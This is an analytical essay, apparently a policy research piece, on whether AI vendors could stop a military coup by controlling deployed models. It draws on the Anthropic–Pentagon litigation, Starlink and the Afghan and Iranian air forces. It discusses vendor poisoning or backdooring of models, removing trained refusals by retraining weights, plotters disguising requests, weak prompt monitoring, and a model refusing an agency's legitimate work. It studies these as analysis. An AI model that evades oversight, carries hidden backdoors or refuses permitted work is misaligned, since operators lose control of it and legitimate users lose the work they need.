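Lin's order is the most detailed public account of what an AI vendor can do to a model after the US military has installed it. The order came out of a dispute over two limits Anthropic placed on military use, in which the department had a strong incentive to show that the company still had some control over its systems.

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors. A deployed model does not learn from use or change by itself. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts that military users type. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

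The department also decides whether to accept the replacement. Before anyone uses a new version in operations, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real military tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests. A vendor that wanted to disable a model by sending a crippled version would have to get it past the customer's testers, who could keep the old one.

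Claude Gov includes one monitoring tool, which gives each prompt a risk score and keeps a record. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In a coup, the scores might show that somebody was asking unusual questions, but the warning would reach only people inside the government or its contractors. It would help only if a loyal person among them had access to the record and checked it in time.

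Anthropic's limits on use are an equally weak physical barrier. Its usage policy for the department banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. A lawful commander might make that call because his department could face a lawsuit if he did not, but officers who are already committing treason would have no reason to.

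A firm that cannot see how its model is used may still hear about it from people. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. As far as the court record shows, the question was not based on technical access to the department's systems, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports in the court file identify the other vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Conversations like this could also alert a vendor to a coup, but they are slow and depend on luck.

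Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in another court, makes the same points about classified systems. It states that once Claude is running in the department's classified environments, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it", and that the company can influence how its models work for the department only before deployment. Neither the brief's summary of the facts nor Lin's order treats air-gapped networks separately, but a vendor that cannot reach a model in a connected government cloud cannot reach one on a network with no connection either.

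Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's executives, who wanted to show that their company was no threat. Nobody in the case reported an independent inspection of the installed models. But the department ran those systems, employed people who could have contradicted the executives, and would have gained a great deal from contradicting them. It offered no evidence against their account, so the account is hard to dismiss, at least for Claude in 2026.

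Other firms may have kept more control. Lin's order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. Anthropic's chief executive dismissed it in an internal memo as "safety theater". The oversight section of OpenAI's contract is blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Anthropic's lawyers described its lack of access as a feature of "existing arrangements". A vendor and a government could agree to different arrangements, such as running the model inside software that stops working unless the vendor renews a licence. Armed forces would be reluctant to accept this, because an enemy who interfered with the renewal could disable the model in wartime.

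### The shutdown that the Pentagon feared

The department first gave a very different account. On 2 March 2026 Michael wrote a four-page memo that became the government's entire rationale for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared "drift", a decline in the model as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

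Michael warned of almost exactly the power that supporters of the dependence argument hope vendors have. If he had been right, a vendor could have stopped Claude during a coup as easily as during a war.

Michael maintained this claim for about three weeks. He told the court in a declaration on 17 March that it was still "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", in which a vendor deliberately corrupts a new version before handing it over.

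Lin treated this retreat as a concession that the original fear was "entirely unfounded". She found nothing in the department's records that described, even in general terms, how Anthropic could have interfered with a running model. The department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious software and did not claim to have found any.

If Michael, a senior official responsible for military technology, could believe, or at least assert, that Anthropic might turn Claude off remotely, plotters could believe it too, and might hesitate to rely on the model. That mistaken belief is a weaker deterrent now that a federal judge has published a detailed explanation of why the company cannot do it.

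The fear of poisoning is harder to dismiss, because a vendor does shape a model before delivery. Lin was still unpersuaded. She wrote that many suppliers of military software could slip something harmful into an update if they wanted to, and that the department tests each new version of Claude and chooses when to install it. The government's lawyers maintained that Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever contract it signed.

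A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, gave that concern more weight in September, when it upheld a separate designation under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that it has no remote "kill switch", and the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association, explains that the judges took the word to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

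The two courts reached opposite legal results, but their passages about control are consistent. Anthropic can influence Claude Gov, but only until delivery. This makes it harder for a vendor to help stop a coup, because when it trains a model, it does not know which officers will turn against the government, or when. It can only build in a general restraint that applies to everyone who uses the model.

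### Refusals that go with the weights

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain tasks. It is stored in the model's weights, so every copy has it from the start, and it works wherever the model runs, including on an air-gapped network. The vendor does not have to notice a coup or respond to it. The vendor's other restraints do not go with the model, since hosted safeguards stay on the vendor's servers and usage policies are only documents.

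In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gives an example of a built-in restriction: Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow broader principles, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described as including respect for privacy and political freedom. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested.

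That remark is the best public evidence that such restraints affect officials as well as ordinary customers, but Lin's order describes only one case. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model. That model is more restrictive than Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The case shows that a model can obstruct an official's legitimate work, but it is little guide to how a military version would respond to a group of plotters.

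Anthropic has published what it wants Claude to do in such a situation. *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, describes the values the company tries to train into the model and lists a few things Claude should never do, whatever its instructions. One is helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of Davidson and colleagues. People who wanted to seize power used to need the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. The company wants Claude to refuse in the same way, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

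Claude's constitution also suggests how to tell legitimate power from illegitimate power. Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely seen as fair, such as an election, or through fraud, coercion and deception. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. An ordinary military coup fails nearly all of these tests, so a model that followed Claude's constitution and understood what was happening should refuse to help.

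However, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and acknowledged in it that some of its specialised models do not fully fit. Claude Gov is a specialised model with restricted access. Anthropic stated in its brief that Claude Gov has different guardrails from standard Claude, which may, for example, refuse to handle classified material. Lin wrote that Claude Gov has only some of standard Claude's layers of protection. Katsas described Anthropic as training Claude on the constitution, without distinguishing between versions. These sources do not establish whether Claude Gov would refuse an officer who asked for help with a coup.

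A refusal of this kind need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand to be able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", since overthrowing the government is not lawful. The two sides could in principle agree on a model that does whatever the law allows and refuses to help with a coup. But somebody has to judge what is lawful when a request is made, and the Pentagon objected to leaving such judgements to a vendor's training. A buyer may also try to bargain refusals away before delivery, as the drafts of OpenAI's contract suggest.

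### How much a refusal would stop

The model also has to recognise a coup when it is asked to help with one, which is difficult for a stored model. Its training data ends at some date, and any later information comes only from its users and the connected data. On an air-gapped network it cannot check the news. If officers describe the arrest of the cabinet as a lawful operation against traitors and supply a forged order from the president, the model may have nothing to check their story against.

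Many of the tasks that plotters need are also routine in an army. Moving a battalion to the capital, drawing up a guard rota and planning how to secure a television station all occur in ordinary exercises. The policy that governed military use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a request to break into a network would not in itself be suspicious. A model that refused all such work would be useless to the armed forces, and the department's testers would probably reject it. A useful model must therefore help with most of the tasks involved in a coup, and refuse only when the context shows that they are part of one.

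It is also dangerous for a model to wrongly refuse the loyal side. During a coup, loyal forces move troops, arrest officers and take over broadcasting stations just as the plotters do, and both sides claim to defend the constitution. A cautious model might refuse both, which, like a shutdown of Maven, could hurt the government more than the plotters.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it, which can weaken or remove its refusals. A trained refusal is therefore a much better safeguard against people who only use a model than against those who hold its weights. Most officers in a conspiracy would only have accounts on a system that other people administer, and they would need to recruit some of those people to get the weights. A faction that had already seized power would not have this problem, because it would control the state's engineers and computers.

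Trained refusals are thus most useful early, while plotters are hiding among ordinary users and do not yet control the computers that run the model. Refusals could deny a small group some help with planning, propaganda or finding opponents, or at least force its members to disguise their requests. Nobody has published a test of how often a military model would refuse in a realistic coup scenario, where the user does not announce a plan to overthrow the government. Without such tests, a government that counts on refusals has to trust the vendor's description of its own training.

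### Live services and Starlink

A vendor has far more power over a service that it must keep supplying. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has carried messages, drone video and targeting data for Ukrainian troops since the first weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. The troops have the terminals, but the terminals work only if SpaceX's satellites and ground stations accept their signals.

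In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection as they approached, and Elon Musk refused an urgent request to extend coverage to the area. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched the service off during the attack, but later corrected this because coverage near Crimea had not been active. SpaceX still affected the outcome by declining to extend its service, which is easier to defend in public than shutting it off.

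According to sources cited by Reuters in July 2025, Musk took a more drastic step in late September 2022, when he ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, troops lost contact with one another and with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the account is right, one executive interrupted an army's communications during a battle. Michael feared that Anthropic might do the same, but Anthropic had no means to do so.

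The Starlink episode shows how the third premise of the dependence argument can hold. It does not show that a vendor could stop an AI model, because Starlink is a communications service. But a hosted model is also a live service, and a stored model may depend on one if its data arrive over a commercial satellite link. A drone unit that loses its link may be unable to use the model's output even if the model still works.

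SpaceX can deny service by location, which works along a front line because the two armies are mostly in different places. In a coup, both sides are in the same capital, often on the same streets, so cutting off the area would disconnect both. To cut off only the plotters, the vendor would need to know which terminals they held. A loyal defence ministry might be able to supply a list, but only if it was still functioning and knew which units had defected.

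It is still unknown whether the company, a government or anyone at all ordered the disputed slowdown of Starlink in autumn 2026. Officers whose connection slowed during a coup might be just as unsure of the cause, since congestion, a technical fault and jamming can all look much the same from a terminal. This uncertainty could protect a vendor's employees from reprisals, but it would also make slowing the service a poor deterrent, because later plotters would have no clear example of a vendor stopping a coup.

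## How long would a stored model stay useful without its vendor?

Judge Lin found that a deployed copy of Claude does not change by itself, and this is true of any model's weights. A copy that can answer a question today could still answer it in ten years on a working computer. If the vendor stopped cooperating, a faction using the model would lose only what the vendor would have supplied later, mainly new versions and help with repairs. How much that loss would matter depends on how long the faction needs the model and how fast everything around the model changes.

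### What changes around the model

If the faction controls the machines as well as the weights, no cloud firm can switch them off. Its first technical problems might then come from expired certificates and licences. Computers on a network identify themselves to one another with digital certificates, which often last a year or less, and some commercial software licences last about as long. When a certificate expires, programs can fail to connect even though nothing is broken. An administrator who knows the system can usually renew an internal certificate quickly, but a newcomer might take days to work out why the connections failed.

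Software flaws are more dangerous, because opponents can exploit them. A model runs on top of operating systems, databases and other programs, all of which contain undiscovered flaws. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't been patched, sometimes within days. An air-gapped network keeps most of these attackers out. In a coup, however, some insiders may be loyal to the government and still have working passwords. Models like Claude Mythos would help them find flaws to exploit.

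A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. If dissidents find a wording that a censorship model fails to flag, they can use it until somebody retrains the model or adds a filter. Opponents with a copy of the model could search for such wordings in private and save the best ones until they need them.

Changes in data cause problems more slowly. Each of Maven's many sources needs a connection that reads data in a particular format. If a satellite company changes how its files are arranged, that connection fails until an engineer rewrites it, but the other sources keep working. Over several months, gaps would appear in the map. Staff would also have to keep giving the model documents that identify new ministers and explain what the latest decrees require.

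Chips fail too, but a data centre loses them gradually. If a tenth of a faction's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 81 per cent would still work after two years, 59 per cent after five and 35 per cent after ten. The faction could cope by running fewer copies of the model or waiting longer for answers. A fault in the cooling, power supply or central network equipment is worse because it can stop a whole hall at once. A cautious faction would want spare parts for these systems and technicians who can fit them.

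Losing staff makes all these problems harder to fix, and it can happen on the first day. Vendors' engineers might walk out, and some of the forces' own administrators might desert or go into hiding. The model would keep running for a while without them, until something failed that none of the remaining staff understood.

### How far behind the frontier it would fall

Rivals' progress is easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. If the trend continues, a model frozen today will trail the best available model by about 0.3 points after a week, 7 after six months and 28 after two years.

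Comparing particular models shows how much a difference in points means. xAI's Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scores 153.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a day later, scores 161.1. That gap is about six months of progress. The Pentagon buys from both firms. The leading model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130.0, and the leading model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. This two-year gap is somewhat wider than the trend implies because reasoning models arrived during that period.

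A week's progress is too small to detect, because Epoch AI's margin of error for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The top score also rises in steps rather than continuously, and no model released in the two months after Fable 5 beat its score. A copy of Fable 5 saved in June would still have matched the best public model in mid-August.

Another group, METR, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model should complete half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Researchers have estimated that the frontier's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months more recently. The table uses both rates.

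| Time since the freeze | Lag on the Epoch AI index | Frontier horizon as a multiple of the frozen model's, doubling every 7 months | The same, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.3 points | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Six months | 7 points | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Two years | 28 points | 11 | 64 |

METR's estimate of the doubling rate is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from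 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can grade. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from such tests with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, according to Naam. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. Governing a country after a coup is mostly such work, so a frozen model might fall behind more slowly there than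 the table suggests.

Other evidence points to a faster decline. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict unseen text from the company's own code before any further training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Nobody knows how much of this will turn into practical ability, and Epoch AI's index, which runs to August, shows no similar acceleration. Even if the index rose seven times as fast, a stored model would fall less than 2 points behind in a week, which is within the margin of error for a single model. After six months it would be almost 50 points behind, and the estimates for a long period of rule would greatly understate the decline.

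### Days, months and years

A faction that needs a model only for the first days of a coup loses almost nothing if the vendor withholds updates. The version on a classified network may already be months old because testing takes time, but loyal officers on the same network have the same version. An expired certificate or sabotage by a loyal administrator might still disable the model that week, but neither depends on the vendor's decision.

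How useful a stored model remains over several months of consolidation depends on the task. Much of the work new rulers want from AI, such as sorting personnel files, transcribing telephone calls and drafting decrees, does not get harder when somebody else's model improves. A model that could do this work on the night of the coup can still do it months later.

In cyber attack and defence, by contrast, the result depends on how the two sides compare. The same is true of spotting forged messages and guessing what an opponent will do next. A lag of 7 points could matter in these tasks if the regime's opponents have the newer model. Those opponents might be loyal commanders in another province, a government in exile, a foreign intelligence agency or activists with ordinary commercial accounts. A vendor hurts the regime more if it keeps supplying the other side, because withholding its next model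 from everyone in the country leaves the two sides level.

A regime that hopes to rule for years has a more serious problem, because after two years its model would be about as far behind the newest ones as Claude 3.5 Sonnet is behind Claude Fable 5. Its opponents could then find flaws in its systems that its own model could neither find nor repair. But the regime would have had those two years to look for a newer model elsewhere, perhaps an open-weight one, and withheld updates would do lasting harm only if it could not get one.

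### The Afghan Air Force after its contractors left

Armed forces have lost their suppliers before. The Afghan Air Force, a recent and well-documented case, flew aircraft that American-funded contractors maintained. In March 2021 John Sopko, the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, warned that without contractors, no Afghan aircraft could remain "combat-effective for more than a few months". He was quoting the command that trained the Afghans, according to the defence publisher Janes. Sopko said that he and many others thought losing the contractors might do more damage than losing the remaining American troops.

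The weakness came partly from how the Americans and their allies had built the force. They concentrated on training pilots. Gannon, reporting for the Associated Press on an audit by Sopko's office, SIGAR, wrote that they had not made training a priority for 86 per cent of air force personnel, including support staff. The audit itself records progress in flying and ground-crew skills but lists dependence on contractors' logistic support among the force's continuing problems.

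The contractors left in May and June. According to SIGAR figures in *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021), the share of AC-208s, a small attack plane, that were ready to fly fell from about 93 per cent in April and May to 63 per cent in June. The share of Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77 per cent to 39 per cent. A former senior officer quoted by Air University told SIGAR that every aircraft that had battle damage or needed maintenance was grounded.

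Besides the missing contractors, Taliban attacks across the country and a shortage of American air support were also causes. According to another Janes report, crews were flying every type of aircraft at least 25 per cent past its recommended maintenance schedule. Heavy use and the lack of mechanics made each other worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* reports that, as a result, soldiers in isolated bases ran out of ammunition or died because nobody could fly them to a hospital. The government collapsed in August, before the "few months" in the forecast had passed.

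A faction with a stored model could be in a similar position if it had many users but few people who could repair the system. GenAI.mil has many users, but they don't learn how to rebuild a server by using a chat window. If the faction was also fighting for survival, it would be running its computers hard while the people who understood them were leaving.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran shows how long a force can last with better preparation. Before the 1979 revolution, the Shah's government received 79 F-14 Tomcats, then among the most advanced fighters. Afterward, the American technicians went home, the United States stopped supplying parts, and Iraq invaded in September 1980. Iran still flew F-14s throughout the eight-year war, and some were flying more than forty years after the revolution.

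Iran kept its F-14s flying by accepting a smaller fleet. Mechanics stripped grounded aircraft for parts, local workshops copied other parts, and buyers abroad smuggled in what the workshops could not make. Estimates of how many aircraft could fly at once differ widely. The US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, and the Pentagon had many of them shredded to keep their parts from reaching Iran, which suggests American officials still took the smuggling seriously.

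Iran had advantages that Afghanistan lacked. It had bought a large stock of spare parts, the Americans had trained many of its technicians, and about a year and a half passed between the revolution and Iraq's invasion. The two cases suggest that a force that loses support can be crippled within weeks or keep operating for decades, depending on which skilled staff stay, what spare parts it has and how heavily it uses its equipment. A faction could improve its position on all three before a coup, for example by recruiting administrators and hoarding chips.

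On maintenance alone, a stored model should outlast a fighter aircraft whose supplier has withdrawn. Running the model doesn't wear out its weights the way flying wears out an engine, and anyone with a storage drive can make a perfect spare copy. A data centre with dead chips can usually keep working at reduced capacity, while an aircraft missing one vital part cannot fly. Many businesses also buy the same chips, whereas an F-14's parts fit almost nothing else.

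A stored model becomes outdated much sooner than a fighter aircraft, however. Iran's F-14s could still threaten Iraqi aircraft in 1988, almost a decade after the supplier left, because fighters improve slowly and Iraq had nothing that made them useless. No AI model from 2024 is close to the best models in 2026. A regime also may not learn that its opponents have a better model until they have already used it to break into its network, whereas an air force can see a newer enemy aircraft on radar and try to avoid it.

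## What happened when a vendor refused the Pentagon's terms?

In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's new contract terms, and the Pentagon then expelled the company. Unlike the Afghan and Iranian air forces, the Pentagon had other suppliers. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when an AI vendor and a large military disagree, but it was with a lawful government over the terms of a contract, and Anthropic never withdrew its service.

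### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good until late 2025. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in a ruling that, apart from objecting to Claude's usage limits, officials had only praised its performance.

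In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first remove all its limits on use and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract to buy AI for the department.

Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei explained both in emails to Michael. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one.

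Neither limit mentions coups, but they cover two of the things a faction would most want from AI after taking power: a way to watch the population, and machines to replace soldiers who might disobey. A vendor that withholds these uses from every customer doesn't have to recognise a coup when it happens. But Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract, which plotters could ignore.

### The ultimatum and the ban

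Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private firms to supply what it needs for national defence. He could then have tried to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

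The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to lose. Lin later took this as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage. But the threats complemented each other as pressure on a vendor, because the first made refusal expensive and the second might have made it impossible. Hegseth carried out only the first, so the dispute never tested whether the act can force an AI company to drop its limits.

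Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. In the same statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during those months, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accountants. OpenAI announced its own deal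 with the Pentagon within hours.

The paperwork came afterwards. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That same morning Michael, who had just described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile company, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The appeals court dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny.)

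Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon to drop Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. This was probably because fewer of their systems relied on Claude. The Pentagon had built it into classified networks and Maven.

More than a hundred businesses also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the measures by then.

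### A banned model in a war

While the department was removing Claude, the United States was at war with Iran. Toh and Mullins write that Maven, whose tools include Anthropic's models, facilitated strikes there. The military was therefore fighting with the help of a product that its leaders had just declared a danger to national security. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the department also contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

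The department did need Claude, since even an order from the president could not remove it from military systems quickly. But that need gave Anthropic no control over the war. The company could not access the installed copies, and Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that the company had ever tried to interfere with an operation. The department also didn't face a sudden withdrawal in the middle of a campaign, because Anthropic had offered an orderly handover.

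The Pentagon could hire other vendors to do what Claude did, but parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model that month.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the first applies only to the defence department and the second to purchasing across the federal government. Challenges to a designation under the second law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

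| | Defence law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Government-wide law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
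| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin suspended the measures that were before her on 26 March. Her final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every claim. She held that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the defence law concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

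Lin also found fault with the procedure. Under the department's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his powers. She also stressed that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

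In September Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. They read the broader law as not requiring a bad motive. CCIA explains that they took "deny", another word in its definition, to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a vendor that openly refuses to permit a use can be a supply chain risk. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

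Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority thought the president and the defence secretary should weigh that danger against the dangers of unconstrained AI, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

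Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings can stand together, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. In practice the Pentagon needed only one valid designation, and it has one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,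 predicts that the full court will probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The September ruling weakens the argument that dependence on AI vendors restrains military coups, unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses it. A vendor that openly limits military use now risks losing the military as a customer, and other vendors have seen that happen. The firm that held out longest is the one the Pentagon has removed from its classified networks. The remaining firms accepted broad terms from a lawful department, so they are not necessarily more willing to help a coup, but they have less reason to include limits that might obstruct a faction attempting one.

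### How complete the replacement is

On 10 September, 189 days after the removal order, Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other vendors. The department was by then nine days past its own 180-day limit. Vincent reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month.

The courts may have slowed the move. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece from April, mentions reports that the administration was obeying Lin's injunction and letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude. The department was then no longer rushing to meet the 180-day deadline, and it might have finished sooner under more pressure.

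According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But he had led the break with Anthropic, so he had good reason to present it as a success.

In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Those reports date from March, when the work had barely begun, so they do not contradict Michael's figure from September. Toh and Mullins's doubt about the replacement's quality is harder to answer, because a count of workloads moved does not measure how well the new model handles them.

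A second replacement should be quicker than the first, because engineers have now connected several rival models to the classified networks.

### Google's exit from Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI vendor once before, when Google left Project Maven. Thousands of Google's employees protested against the work, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract. In their account of the project after Google left, Toh and Mullins name Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai.

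Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, but the project continued. They also helped create the Pentagon's current dependence on Palantir, which built its position in Maven after Google left. Google later dropped its refusal and signed one of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks.

Maven was about a year old in 2018 and few commands relied on it, so replacing a vendor was easy. Replacing Palantir today would be far harder. But Google gave its customer time, as Anthropic did eight years later. It announced that it would let a contract lapse and did not shut anything down immediately. Neither case shows how armed forces would cope if a vendor they relied on stopped work without warning, as the dependence argument requires a vendor to do in a coup.

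### What carries over to a coup

OpenAI signed a contract within hours of the ban, but moving the classified work took more than six months. That is far too slow to help a faction on the first night of a coup, but a faction that held on that long could replace a vendor much as the Pentagon did, if another vendor was willing and kept its engineers.

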